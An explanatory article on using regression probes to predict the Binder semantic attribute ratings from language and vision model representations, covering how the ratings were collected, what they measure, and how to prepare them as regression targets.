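# Predicting the Binder semantic ratings from language and vision models: method, results and interpretation

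## Word meanings as ratings, and how a regression probe works

The Binder semantic ratings are a public set of human judgments about the meanings of 535 English words. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, asked paid online workers how strongly each word brings to mind each of 65 kinds of experience, such as colour, loudness, pain, duration and fear, and then averaged the answers. The ratings were made for brain science, but language technology researchers soon began using them to test models. A language or vision model encodes each word or picture as a long list of numbers that people cannot interpret directly. Researchers use regression to test whether the human ratings can be predicted from these numbers, and they take a small prediction error as a sign that the model represents what the words mean.

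### Two descriptions of a duck

A concept here is what a word stands for in one of its senses, such as "duck" meaning the bird. Psychologists have two ways of writing down what people know about a concept.

An older way to describe word meanings is to ask people to list the properties of a concept. These lists are called feature norms, and the classic English set, which Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005, covers 541 nouns for concrete things. Students at three universities received forms with concept names and ten blank lines to fill. *Domain Embeddings for Generating Complex Descriptions of Concepts in Italian Language* (2024) reprints the properties listed for the duck: it is a bird and an animal, has wings, feathers, a beak and webbed feet, swims, flies, waddles, quacks, migrates, lays eggs, lives in water and in ponds, and is hunted by people. To use these lists in calculations,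 researchers give every property a column, about 2,500 in all, and enter the number of participants who named it for each concept. The duck has nonzero entries in about fifteen columns, and Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, point out that most entries across the whole set are zero.

Binder and colleagues asked each person who rated "duck" a fixed set of questions about it, rather than asking for a list. There was one question for each of 65 aspects of experience, called attributes. Each answer is a salience rating, a number from 0 to 6 for how strongly the rater associates the attribute with the concept. Instructions that the Medical College of Wisconsin, Binder's institution, wrote for a separate ratings study illustrate the task: "strawberry" might deserve a 5 or 6 for colour, "freedom" a 0, and "firewood" something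 in between. A word's mean rating for an attribute is the average over its raters, usually just under 30 people. In the data, "duck" has a row of 65 such means.

The two descriptions overlap only partly. "Quacks" is close to the attribute Sound, and "waddles" is close to Biomotion, which covers movement like that of a living thing. No attribute corresponds to egg-laying. The ratings also include a number for how much a duck frightens people, which the list lacks. If ducks frighten nobody, that number is still recorded, but it is low.

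### Gaps in the lists

When people list a concept's features, they leave out most of what they know about it. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, note that people in the McRae norms listed teeth for the tiger but not for the cat. Presumably teeth come to mind sooner with tigers. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, point out that most people list a long neck for giraffes and swans and for little else, but most agree, when asked, that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have one too.

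Suresh and colleagues also estimated the size of the gap. They collected property lists for 786 concrete objects, then used two language models to judge the millions of pairings of concept and property that no participant had produced. This raised the average number of properties per concept from about 20 to about 700. The figure is uncertain, because they tested the models only on pairs where all the human judges agreed, and the judges had split on about 40% of the pairs. Still, the additions were informative. Suresh and colleagues picked out 1,424 cases in which the original and filled-in lists gave different answers about which of two things was more like a third. The original lists, for example, put an accordion closer to a geyser than to a flute. A majority of the students they asked chose the filled-in lists' answer in 86% of these cases.

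Gaps of this kind are a serious problem for regression, because a zero in the McRae table can mean either that the property is false of the concept or only that nobody wrote it down. A regression that correctly predicted teeth for the cat would be scored as wrong.

When people list a concept's properties, they also tend to favour those that are easy to put into words. Kremer and Baroni (2010), in *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian*, observe that it is easier to write that people use a door than to explain where the handle is and how big it is. People recognise animals by the way they move, but they struggle to describe the movement, except in a few cases such as the jumping frog. Kremer and Baroni also cite a warning from McRae's group that participants favour properties that distinguish a concept from others, so properties shared by very many things rarely appear. The lists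 are also short. In Kremer and Baroni's own study, school pupils had one minute per concept and produced about five phrases in that time.

Binder and colleagues objected on more theoretical grounds. They argued that wings, feathers and beaks are themselves concepts with properties, so breaking a concept into such parts never arrives at basic components, and that the brain has no system specifically for feathers. They therefore chose attributes for which brain research suggests distinct neural systems. The drawback is that properties outside the questionnaire can show up only indirectly. For example, no attribute concerns transport, but when the researchers grouped the animals by the similarity of their ratings, the camel and the horse, the only two in the set that people use for transport, came out together. Both had higher ratings than the rest for leg movement and for benefit to people.

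### How a model encodes a word

A representation vector is the list of numbers a trained model uses to encode a word or an image. Its contents depend on the kind of model.

A static word embedding is a table with one fixed vector for each spelling. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (Utsumi, 2018) built several such tables from English Wikipedia and a corpus of contemporary American English, with 300 numbers per word. Some methods learn these numbers by predicting which words occur near a given word, and others by counting the words that occur near it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Since the table has only one row for "duck", the bird and the act of lowering one's head share a vector.

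A transformer language model, the type behind current chatbots, also starts from a table, but it then passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the vector of every word, or piece of a word, using the vectors around it. The vector for "duck" therefore differs between "we fed the duck" and "the doorway is low, so duck", and the researcher has to choose which sentence and which layer to take the concept's vector from. Oneata and colleagues averaged each word's vector over ten sentences.

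An image encoder usually cuts a photograph into small square patches, turns the pixels of each patch into a vector and passes these vectors through similar layers. Some encoders learn from pictures alone, for instance by filling in patches hidden during training, while others learn to match pictures with their captions. To represent a concept rather than a single example of it, Oneata and colleagues averaged the vectors over the patches and then over many pictures of the same concept. The pictures came from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 object concepts. Because THINGS covers only objects that can be photographed, it includes just 155 of the Binder words.

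None of these numbers is labeled. There is no reason to expect the 212th coordinate to represent loudness, and information about loudness may be spread over hundreds of coordinates. Looking for it therefore requires a second, much simpler model.

### The probe

That simpler model is the probe: it predicts a property from another model's representation vectors while those vectors stay fixed. The researcher first freezes the language or vision model, so that nothing in the procedure can alter it, and takes one vector x for each concept. Next comes the choice of an attribute, say Loud. The researcher puts some of the words aside and uses the rest, the training words, to fit the equation

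ŷ = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here d is the number of coordinates in the vector, ŷ (read "y-hat") is the predicted mean rating, w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimize the sum of squared differences between ŷ and the actual mean rating y over the training words. The researcher then puts the vectors of the held-out words into the equation and compares the predictions with the actual mean ratings. Each attribute needs its own w and b, which makes 65 probes for one model. This is the simplest form of the method, and some studies replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

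The probe must be tested on words held out of training, because a perfect fit on the training words is not evidence about the model. With vectors of 300 coordinates, the probe has 301 adjustable numbers. When it is trained on only 155 words, it can generally match every rating exactly, even if the ratings have been shuffled among the words.

### Measuring the error on three words

A toy case shows how the scoring works. Suppose that a model encodes each word by a single number x, and that the mean ratings for Loud are 0 for "feather", 2 for "duck" and 5 for "thunder". (All the numbers here are invented.) With so few words it would be wasteful to set one aside for good, so each takes a turn as the held-out word while the probe learns from the other two. This rotation is cross-validation. A straight line through two points is easy to work out by hand:

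| Held-out word | x | Mean rating y | Line through the other two words | Prediction ŷ | Error ŷ − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feather | 1 | 0 | ŷ = 3x − 4 | −1 | −1 |
| duck | 2 | 2 | ŷ = 2.5x − 2.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| thunder | 3 | 5 | ŷ = 2x − 2 | 4 | −1 |

The prediction for "feather" is below 0 because the equation doesn't limit predictions to the scale's range of 0 to 6.

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the typical size of an error in rating points. It is the square root of the average squared error: √((1 + 0.25 + 1) / 3) ≈ 0.87. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 2 points raises the RMSE more than two errors of 1 point. Whether 0.87 is good depends on how widely the ratings vary. Here, always guessing the average rating of the two training words would give an RMSE of 3.08.

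Correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the ratings. The ordinary (Pearson) coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and for these three words it is 0.94. If every prediction were 2 points higher, the correlation would still be 0.94, but the RMSE would rise from 0.87 to 1.66. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the words, which is right in this example, so it equals 1. Utsumi preferred rank correlation to squared error because order mattered more for the purpose than absolute values. The choice matters because a probe can put the words in the right order and still be far off in rating points.

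Predicted and actual ratings can also be correlated in two ways, and Utsumi reports both. The attribute-wise correlation compares them for one attribute, such as Loud, across all the words. The word-wise correlation compares them for one word, such as "duck", across its 65 attributes.

Real studies rotate the held-out words in the same way on a larger scale. Utsumi held out each of 535 words in turn and fitted the mapping on the other 534. Oneata and colleagues divided their words into five groups and held out each group in turn, then repeated this with a new division and averaged the ten results.

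### From prediction to interpretation

Researchers have fitted these regressions for two reasons, and they need a low error to show different things in each case. The first reason is to save money. Turton and colleagues (2020), in *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, note that paying people to rate a vocabulary of useful size would cost too much, whereas a good regression can estimate ratings for unrated words. For this purpose, the regression needs to be accurate on new words, and it hardly matters how it achieves that accuracy.

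The other reason is to find out what the model has encoded, and there it matters a great deal. Oneata and colleagues conclude from their probes that image encoders with some training on language show "strong conceptual awareness". They also describe how a probe could do well with much less. In their version of the McRae norms, everything that tastes good is a food, and food is recognisable by sight. A probe could therefore predict "tastes good" fairly well from a vector that separated food from everything else and held no information about taste. The Binder ratings may have the same problem, since musical instruments as a group score high on the sound attributes and a probe might only need to pick out the instruments.

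Close predictions show at least that a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's vectors follows human ratings for words outside the probe's training data. They don't by themselves show that the vectors encode loudness rather than something that usually accompanies it, and they are even weaker evidence that the model understands what "thunder" means.

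## How the Binder ratings were collected and what each number means

Some attribute ratings measure less than their names suggest, which affects what we can conclude when a probe predicts them. A high mean rating for Colour, for instance, means that raters thought of the thing as having a typical colour, but it doesn't indicate which colour. These limits come from how Binder and colleagues chose their attributes and worded their questions.

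### Kinds of experience instead of properties

Binder and colleagues rejected listed properties, such as having feathers, as basic components of meaning, because a feather is itself a concept and the brain has no system devoted to it. There are also practically endless such properties, even for physical objects alone. Binder and colleagues argued that giving each concept its own brain cell, or small group of cells, would only list the concepts over again. It wouldn't explain how the sight of a feather comes to activate the feather cells and no others, or how the brain learned the connection.

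Lists of properties also don't specify how much each property should count. If "has stripes" counts for enough, a zebra comes out as very similar to a barber pole. Giving each property a fixed weight doesn't solve the problem, because the same property can matter more for one category than for another. In an example from the psychologist Frank Keil, polar bears and washing machines are both typically white, but an animal of another colour is probably not a polar bear, while a washing machine of another colour is still a washing machine.

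Binder and colleagues described concepts by the kinds of experience through which people learn them, and used people's ratings to weight each kind. Other psychologists had already collected similar ratings, but on a narrower range of experience. Lynott and Connell had asked people how strongly they experience things through each of the five senses. Crutch and colleagues had people rate 400 nouns on about a dozen mostly abstract dimensions, such as time, morality and social interaction.

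One principle behind the new selection of attributes was that any aspect of mental experience can contribute to a concept, so feeling afraid, wanting something or working out a problem counts as much as seeing or touching. The attributes can therefore describe abstract words too. "Agreement", for example, has low ratings on most sensory and motor attributes but much higher ratings than "egg" or "bicycle" on Social, Communication and Consequential.

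The other principle is that each attribute should correspond to a neural system that brain imaging can distinguish from others in living people. The system doesn't have to occupy one precise spot or work in isolation, as long as it mainly processes one kind of information. This keeps the list short, because the brain has far fewer such systems than people have words for properties. Researchers chose the attributes based on a review of earlier physiological work and only later tested them against brain recordings.

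### The 65 attributes

The selection produced 65 attributes in 14 domains. The right-hand column explains one attribute from each domain, as it applies to nouns.

| Domain | Attributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Vision, Colour, Pattern, Shape, Complexity, Bright, Dark, Face, Body, Large, Small, Fast, Slow, Motion, Biomotion | Pattern: has a typical surface pattern |
| Somatic | Touch, Temperature, Texture, Weight, Pain | Touch: easy to recognise by touch |
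| Audition | Audition, Loud, Low, High, Sound, Music, Speech | Low: makes a low-pitched sound |
| Gustation | Taste | Taste: has a typical taste |
| Olfaction | Smell | Smell: has a typical smell |
| Motor | Head, Upper Limb, Lower Limb, Practice | Head: involves actions of the face, mouth or tongue |
| Spatial | Landmark, Path, Scene, Near, Toward, Away, Number | Near: often within the rater's reach |
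| Temporal | Time, Duration, Long, Short | Time: happens at a predictable time |
| Causal | Caused, Consequential | Consequential: likely to make other things happen |
| Social | Social, Human, Communication, Self | Human: has intentions or goals like a person's |
| Cognition | Cognition | Cognition: is a form of mental activity |
| Emotion | Benefit, Harm, Pleasant, Unpleasant, Happy, Sad, Angry, Disgusted, Fearful, Surprised | Harm: could hurt the rater or others |
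| Drive | Drive, Needs | Needs: would be hard for the rater to live without |
| Attention | Attention, Arousal | Arousal: makes the rater feel alert or excited |

The sizes of the domains reflect what brain research had found by then. Vision has 15 attributes because there was evidence for distinguishable systems for colour, movement, shape, faces and more. Thinking has only one because many imaging studies had tried to separate working memory, decision-making and reasoning, and kept finding much the same network. There were two rival theories of emotion. According to one, people have a few basic emotions, usually anger, fear, disgust, sadness, happiness and surprise. According to the other, every feeling is a combination of pleasantness and arousal. Binder and colleagues included attributes from both theories in the questionnaire, which made some overlap between attributes likely.

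Binder and colleagues, for example, used a single attribute for all colours. The human brain has a fairly specialised network for colour, and words for things with a typical colour activate areas in or near it, but separate networks for red, green and blue seemed unlikely. In monkeys, cells that prefer similar colours cluster together, but the clusters are 0.05 to 0.1 millimetres across, too small for brain imaging. Languages also divide the spectrum differently, while the layout of colour cells is presumably the same in speakers of all languages.

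Binder and colleagues treated opposites less consistently. They made Large and Small separate attributes because pictures of buildings activate different parts of the visual system from pictures of insects, even when the pictures are the same size. They knew of no comparable evidence for hot and cold, rough and smooth, or heavy and light, so they merged each pair into one attribute. By the same reasoning, brightness should have been a single attribute. Some cells respond more to light and others to dark, but imaging can't separate these cells if they are intermingled, and in their discussion of colour Binder and colleagues write that they assumed a single system for brightness too. The questionnaire nevertheless has both Bright and Dark. Loud has no opposite because few words apart from "whisper" refer specifically to a soft sound, and a zero on Loud seemed good enough for "silence".

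Practice records the rater's own experience of using the thing. It was included because research suggested that the brain's response to an action depends on having performed it. Most people strongly associate a piano with hand and arm movements, for example, but most have never learned to make those movements. The ratings reflect this distinction, since hand tools and musical instruments did not differ reliably on Upper Limb, but tools were rated much higher on Practice.

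### The words

Binder and colleagues collected ratings for 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives. They took all the verbs and adjectives and 141 of the nouns from Knowledge Representation in Neural Systems, a research programme sponsored by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. Those words were mostly concrete and the nouns came from only a few categories, so the researchers added 293 nouns to cover abstract ideas and allow more comparisons between categories.

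Most of the rated words are concrete. *Investigating Inner Properties of Multimodal Representation and Semantic Compositionality* (2017), which used the ratings to study word vectors, counts 413 concrete words and 122 abstract ones. It also plots the ratings of "dog", which scores mainly on sensory and motor attributes, and "happy", which scores mainly on more abstract ones.

The list is far from a random sample of English. It includes 30 animals, 30 plants, 27 hand tools and 20 musical instruments. The choice of words affects any average over them. For example, artefacts as a group had higher ratings than living things on Music and Landmark, which Binder and colleagues attributed to the large number of instruments and buildings on the list.

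### A rating session

All the questions followed one template. For a noun, the question began "To what degree do you think of this thing as", and it ended with wording for the particular attribute. Verbs and adjectives had wordings of their own, and the meaning sometimes changed along with the grammar:

| Attribute | Noun | Verb | Adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | has a typical or defining colour | has to do with colour or a change of colour | describes a kind of colour |
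| Taste | has a typical or defining taste | has to do with tasting something | describes how something tastes |
| Landmark | has a fixed place, as on a map | involves using a mental map | describes where something is, as on a map |

A high Landmark rating means that a thing such as a church stays in one place, but that an action such as walking involves finding one's way. A probe for Landmark has to fit both meanings with a single set of weights. Binder and colleagues dropped three questions (Complexity for verbs, and Practice and Caused for adjectives) because they could find no sensible wording, so those ratings are missing. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Brain-Based Semantic Representations* page has the complete questions, the ratings and a list of each word's nearest neighbours to download.

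The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Binder and colleagues admitted only workers with a US address who had completed at least 10,000 earlier tasks and had at least 99% of them accepted. The researchers asked for native English speakers but could not verify that the workers were. On average, the workers were 34 years old and had nearly 15 years of education.

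In each session, one worker rated one word on all the attributes. Binder and colleagues wrote two sentences for each word to show its grammatical class and most common sense, and the worker saw one of them throughout the session. The screen for each attribute also gave an example of a word that would receive a high rating and one that might receive a medium rating. The worker chose from a row of buttons below, numbered 0 to 6 and labeled "Not At All", "Somewhat" and "Very Much", or pressed a separate "Not Applicable" button.

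The instructions warned workers that some questions would be nearly nonsensical, such as how far a shoe is an event with a predictable duration. The correct response to these was either 0 or "Not Applicable", and Binder and colleagues later converted every "Not Applicable" to 0. A 0 in the data can therefore mean either that the question didn't fit the concept or that it did and the answer was "not at all". For example, a shoe could get a 0 because it has no duration, and an accident could get a 0 because its duration is unpredictable.

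1,743 workers completed 16,373 sessions. Some had evidently clicked at random or given the same answer throughout. To find them, Binder and colleagues correlated the 65 ratings from each session with the average ratings for the same word, and rejected the session if the correlation was below 0.5. They discarded 1,097 sessions (6.7%), which left an average of 28.6 raters per word and a minimum of 17. The sessions they kept had a mean correlation of 0.785 with the average ratings for the word.

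This correlation check catches careless workers but is a weak test of agreement. Correlation ignores the overall level, so a worker who rated everything one point too high would pass. Many of the 65 questions also have an obvious answer near 0 for a word like "shoe", so two people's ratings can correlate highly across all 65 even if they differ by three points on Pleasant.

### Salience and value

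A salience rating records how much an attribute matters to someone's idea of a concept. For many attributes, it does not record the value, such as the thing's specific colour, temperature or taste.

For nouns, the Colour rating measures roughly how constant and how characteristic a thing's colour is. Binder and colleagues expected the concepts of lemon and coffee to activate the brain's colour system to about the same degree, because both things have a reliable colour. If lemons were brown and coffee were yellow, their Colour ratings could stay the same, but the rating for lemons would fall if they came in many colours. Binder and colleagues say washing machines are not white reliably enough for colour to be central to the concept, unlike stop signs, which are always red.

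Temperature ratings also omit the value (hot or cold), but for a different reason. Binder and colleagues asked one question about being hot and another about being cold, and kept the higher answer. In an invented example, one rater gives "ice" 0 for hot and 6 for cold, and another gives "bonfire" 6 for hot and 0 for cold. Both concepts receive a Temperature rating of 6.

Keeping the higher answer can also hide disagreement between raters. If one rater of "coffee" imagines a hot cup and answers 6 for hot and 0 for cold, and another imagines iced coffee and answers 0 and 6, keeping each person's higher answer gives a mean of 6. Averaging each question across raters first and then taking the higher average would give 3. Binder and colleagues apparently combined the answers person by person, since the individual rows in their quality check have 65 numbers, not 68.

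They handled Weight in the same way, with one question about being heavy and one about being light, so "feather" and "stone", both in the word set, could receive the same high rating for opposite reasons. Texture combines rough and smooth. Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023) point out in *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese* that these three pairs of questions are why some later papers refer to 68 features.

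A high Taste rating means that a thing has a characteristic taste, so honey and mustard can both score high. Raters were not asked whether the taste was sweet, salty or bitter, and no other attribute records the flavour. Pleasant records only whether people like the thing.

Other attributes do contain a value. A thing that people think of as large should score high on Large and low on Small, and the difference between a lemon and a cup of coffee may well show in Bright and Dark. When Binder and colleagues grouped the words by their ratings, the vehicles fell into two groups, with mean Loud ratings of 5.30 and 1.96. The louder group included the rocket and the ambulance, and the quieter group included the sailboat and the escalator. Even these ratings are strengths of association, not measurements in decibels or metres.

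The lists of nearest neighbours show this effect. The words with ratings most similar to those of "blue" are "green", "yellow", "black" and "white". Those closest to "beer" are "rum", "tea", "lemonade" and "coffee", followed by "pie" and "ham". A person could easily tell these apart by colour or taste, but the ratings contain little information that distinguishes them.

A probe that predicted the Colour ratings without error would show that the model's vectors contain information about whether things have a typical colour, but not that they contain information about which colour it is. Testing whether they contain the information that lemons are yellow requires other data, such as lists of properties that include "is yellow".

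Several attributes describe the rater's relation to the thing as much as the thing itself. Near, Practice, Self and Needs concern the rater's own life, and the emotion questions are about how the thing makes the rater feel. The mean rating on Needs, for example, measures how hard American online workers thought it would be to live without something.

### How the ratings change with context and raters

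Each rating applies to a word in the sense and the kind of sentence that the raters saw. Binder and colleagues expected context to make a difference. In their example, a piano's weight matters to someone who has to lift it, and the piano then resembles a couch, while to someone listening to a band it resembles a guitar. They did not measure such shifts, but Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) did in *SCRIBE*. They chose 323 pairs of a concept and a Binder attribute, and had a language model write two sentences for each pair, one meant to weaken the association and one to strengthen it. Then 921 people rated the pairs on the 0 to 6 scale. The average rating was 3.23 for words on their own, 2.67 in the weakening sentences and 4.23 in the strengthening ones.

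These sentences were designed to change the ratings, so ordinary text may well change them less. The result still matters for probing transformer models, because a word's vector changes with the sentence while its mean rating stays fixed.

Kolling and colleagues also found that new raters gave ratings similar to those from 2016. On the same pairs, the correlation between Binder's mean ratings and the new ratings was 84% of the highest that disagreement among the new raters allowed.

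Qiu and colleagues repeated the procedure in Mandarin. They translated the questions and the words, replacing the banjo with the erhu, a Chinese string instrument, and collected 15 sets of ratings per word. The rank correlation with the English ratings averaged 0.68 when compared word by word and 0.59 when compared attribute by attribute. The broad pattern therefore carries over to another language, but the numbers do so only in part. Cultural differences and translation may each explain some of the gap, since Qiu and colleagues sometimes replaced an ambiguous word with a more specific one. The smaller number of raters may also contribute, because an average of 15 raters is less stable than one of nearly 30.

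Binder and colleagues described the ratings as subjective judgments, not objective truth, and expected them to vary with people's background, private associations, motivation and understanding of the instructions. They hoped that averaging the ratings would bring out what is common in the population.

### Overlap between the attributes

The 65 attributes partly overlap in the information they provide. Binder and colleagues measured this overlap with mutual information, which is how much one can learn about one rating from another. On their scale, 0 means that two attributes are independent and 1 means that they are identical. The average over all pairs was only 0.049.

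That average covers 2,080 pairs, and most of them, such as Taste and Duration, have no obvious reason to go together. Pleasant and Happy had by far the highest value, 0.643, and Binder and colleagues suggest that one of the two could be removed. Small and Weight came next with 0.344, followed by Caused and Consequential with 0.312. Whole groups of attributes were also related. For example, the average within the group made up of Face, Speech, Human, Body and Biomotion was 0.320.

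Binder and colleagues calculated these values from individual ratings, which include noise from each rater's mistakes and quirks. Averaging removes much of that noise, so the mean ratings that probes predict are probably more closely related than these values suggest.

They did use mean ratings for a factor analysis, which reduces a large set of measurements to a smaller number of underlying dimensions. They analyzed the 496 nouns and verbs and kept only the 16 factors that were stronger than those found in randomly shuffled data. Together, these factors accounted for 81% of the variance. Some match a single sense, such as hearing, while others combine attributes from several domains. For example, Taste, Smell, Head and Toward form a factor for eating and drinking, in which people move something toward themselves and into the mouth.

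Binder and colleagues take the remaining fifth of the variance as a sign of how complex conceptual knowledge is, and they kept all 65 attributes for their later analyses. Some of that fifth may be noise in the ratings. Either way, a study that reports low errors on all 65 attributes has far fewer than 65 independent results. For example, a model whose vectors predict Pleasant well will almost certainly predict Happy well too.

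The ratings also correlate with features of words unrelated to meaning. Shorter words tend to be rated higher on Near and Needs. Common words tend to be rated higher on Near, Self and Needs, and lower on many sensory attributes. Binder and colleagues suggest that the sensory correlations arise because animals, plants and musical instruments have striking looks and sounds, but people don't talk about them very often. These correlations may be weak, since with so many words a coefficient of 0.17 was enough to pass their strict test. Even so, a vector that encoded how common a word is would help a probe predict some of the ratings slightly better.

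### Categories in the ratings

The ratings separate categories of things clearly. Binder and colleagues compared them with latent semantic analysis, a method from the 1990s that builds word vectors by recording which words occur in which passages of a large text collection. To make the two comparable, they reduced the text-based vectors to 65 numbers per word, though vectors of 300 numbers gave very similar results.

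For each of the 434 nouns, they calculated how similar it was to nouns in its own category and to nouns in other categories, and expressed the difference as Cohen's d, an effect size that gives the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. The average d was 2.64 for the ratings and 1.09 for the text-based vectors. Both place a word closer to members of its own category, but the ratings separate the categories much more clearly.

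This does not make the ratings a better account of meaning in general. Text vectors also tend to be close for words from the same situation, such as "doctor" and "hospital", and that closeness counts as an error in this comparison. Some attributes come close to naming a category, as Music does for instruments and Landmark does for places. The comparison is weak evidence about current language models, whose vectors come from very different methods.

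Binder and colleagues also used a clustering program to sort all 535 words by their ratings, without category labels. When set to produce 28 groups, the program put all 30 animals in one and all 20 musical instruments in another. The exceptions make sense given the attributes. The program grouped "megaphone", "television" and "cellphone" with the instruments, presumably because they also make sounds, and it grouped "hair" with tools and furniture instead of the other body parts. It also found distinctions that the researchers had not made beforehand, such as separating festive events like parties and carnivals from verbal ones like debates and apologies.

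Of the 65 attributes, 57 distinguish abstract things from concrete ones, and 21 distinguish living things from artefacts. A probe could therefore roughly predict many ratings from a vector that encoded only a word's category.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Binder and colleagues call their study a preliminary exploration and consider both the choice of attributes and the wording of the questions "almost certainly imperfect". They warn that the category differences may not hold for other samples of words. They also say the similarities between words still needed checking against people's own similarity judgments.

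Binder and colleagues did not examine whether the attributes explain how people perform on word tasks, such as deciding quickly whether a string of letters is a word. Psychologists regard such tasks as the standard test of a theory of word meaning. *Reward as a facet of word meaning*, a later study that collected motivation ratings for 8,601 words, notes this omission.

A more basic doubt is whether 65 kinds of experience are enough to express some concepts. Binder and colleagues give the example of male and female. For adult humans, differences in appearance, feelings and social life might be enough to separate the two concepts. But people also apply the words to animals, plants and electrical connectors, and the experiences in these cases have little or nothing in common. Binder and colleagues concede that people get much of this knowledge through language, and that its connection to experience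 is very indirect.

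## Preparing the mean ratings as regression targets

The Binder ratings need some preparation before a probe can learn from them. A few cells are empty, one word appears twice, and every mean rating contains some error because it averages only about 30 people's ratings. Researchers handle the empty cells and the repeated word differently, so they report 62, 65, 67 or 68 attributes and 534 or 535 words for nominally the same data. Some also use only part of the word list, which affects the results far more.

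Preparing the ratings produces a target matrix, Y, with a row for each word and a column for each attribute. Each column contains the values y that one probe learns to predict. With all 535 words and 65 attributes included, Y has 34,775 cells.

### Counting attributes and words

The 68 questions yield 65 ratings because Temperature, Texture and Weight each combine two questions, such as hot and cold. Kolling and colleagues list all 68 before merging them. The Medical College of Wisconsin offers the 65 merged ratings for download, so nobody can use them to train a probe for Hot alone.

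The count of 62 attributes excludes three that Binder and colleagues asked about for only some word classes. The 62 verbs lack ratings for Complexity, and the 39 adjectives lack ratings for Practice and Caused. This leaves 62 + 39 + 39 = 140 empty cells, or 0.4% of the full table. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) removed all three attributes and one duplicated word, which left 534 × 62 = 33,108 ratings.

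Oneata and colleagues report 65 attributes in their main text and 67 in an appendix, without explaining the difference. The discrepancy can't affect their averages much. Even if the two extra attributes had errors half a point larger than the rest, they would raise an average over 67 attributes by only 0.015.

Herasimchyk and colleagues don't name the duplicated word. It may be "used", which Binder and colleagues list as a verb but which can also be an adjective, as in "a used car". Searching the word column for repeats would settle the question. If the two rows are for different word classes, their ratings may differ for good reason. But a static word embedding has only one vector for both, so a probe has to predict the same rating for each. Removing a row avoids this but loses one entry. With a transformer model, a researcher could keep both rows and take each vector from a sentence that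 uses the word in the relevant class.

### Filling or avoiding the empty cells

There are several ways to deal with the 140 gaps:

| Option | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the three attributes | 535 words, 62 attributes | Loses 1,465 valid ratings |
| Drop the verbs and adjectives | 434 nouns, 65 attributes | Loses 6,425 valid ratings |
| Leave out the unrated words for the three affected probes only | 473 words for Complexity, 496 for Practice and Caused, 535 for the rest | Errors for different attributes come from different words |
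| Enter 0 | 535 words, 65 attributes | Rewards a probe for recognising word classes |
| Enter the attribute's average | 535 words, 65 attributes | Scores the probe on invented ratings |

Entering 0 for a missing rating is consistent with how Binder and colleagues treated "Not Applicable" answers, all of which they turned into 0, but it would give all 62 verbs the same Complexity rating. A probe could then predict that rating just by detecting that a word is a verb. Entering the average could also leak information about the test words into training, if the researcher calculates it from all the words, including the held-out ones.

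Leaving out the unrated words keeps the most data and works well when each attribute has its own probe. Methods that fit all the attributes together usually need complete rows, which may be why researchers often drop the three attributes instead. Utsumi reports results for all 535 words and 65 attributes without explaining what values filled the empty cells.

With so few missing ratings, the choice hardly changes an average over all attributes. It matters more for individual columns such as Complexity, where 12% of the ratings are missing. Dropping Practice also loses the ratings of people's own experience of using things. Losing Caused may matter less, because its meaning nearly reverses between word classes. For nouns, a high rating means that something else caused the thing, but for verbs it means that the action causes a change.

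Binder and colleagues faced a similar choice in their factor analysis. They left out the adjectives to keep Practice and Caused. They must also have left out Complexity, because one of their test statistics has 2,016 degrees of freedom, which is the number of pairs among 64 attributes.

### What the 155 photographed concepts leave out

Restricting the word list to the 155 concepts in THINGS, as Oneata and colleagues did, removes 71% of it, and the removed words are not a random sample. They include all 62 verbs, all 39 adjectives and all 99 abstract nouns, such as "analogy", "envy" and "truce". They must also include most or all of the 60 nouns for events, such as "debate" and "flood".

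That leaves the 275 nouns for concrete objects, of which THINGS lacks at least 120. Many of the missing nouns are probably among the 92 that name people, groups and places, such as "mayor", "jury" and "prison". These counts come from the published article. Utsumi notes that the category labels in the online data differ slightly, and Binder and colleagues' comparisons include two more artefacts and two more living things than their category list does. Anyone who selects words by category should therefore record which labels they used.

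The smaller set has two advantages. Binder and colleagues asked all 65 questions about nouns, so the 155 × 65 table has no gaps. Each attribute also has a single wording, so its meaning doesn't shift between word classes.

The disadvantage is that many attributes lose the words that scored highest on them. Binder and colleagues found that abstract nouns were rated higher than living things and artefacts on the attributes for time, cause and social life, and on most attributes for negative emotions. Without the abstract nouns, these columns probably contain mostly low ratings. Suppose Duration ratings run from 0 to 5 over the full list but only from 0 to 1 over the photographed objects. A probe that always predicted 0.5 for the objects would never be off by more than 0.5. An RMSE from the 155 words is therefore not comparable with one from all 535.

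Restricting the word list can also change what an attribute measures. Over the full list, Cognition ratings separate words like "belief" and "knowledge" from words like "chair". Among objects, the ratings reflect only weaker associations. For example, musical instruments had higher Cognition ratings than tools or vehicles, so a probe could predict the ratings for objects fairly well by recognising instruments. Its success would be poor evidence that the model encodes anything about thinking.

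### How averaging reduces rater noise

Imagine asking everyone in the population from which the raters came about a word and an attribute, and averaging the answers. Call this average the shared judgment, t. The published mean rating y comes from a sample of n people, so it differs from t by some amount e that depends on who happened to take part:

y = t + e, where e has variance s²/n

Here s is the standard deviation of the individual ratings, which measures how much raters disagree about that word and attribute. The noise in the mean rating shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many raters.

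If s were 1.5 rating points, for example, the noise would be 1.5/√28.6 ≈ 0.28 points for a word with the average number of raters, 28.6. It would be 0.36 points for a word with 17 raters, the fewest in the data, and 0.26 for one with 33, the most.

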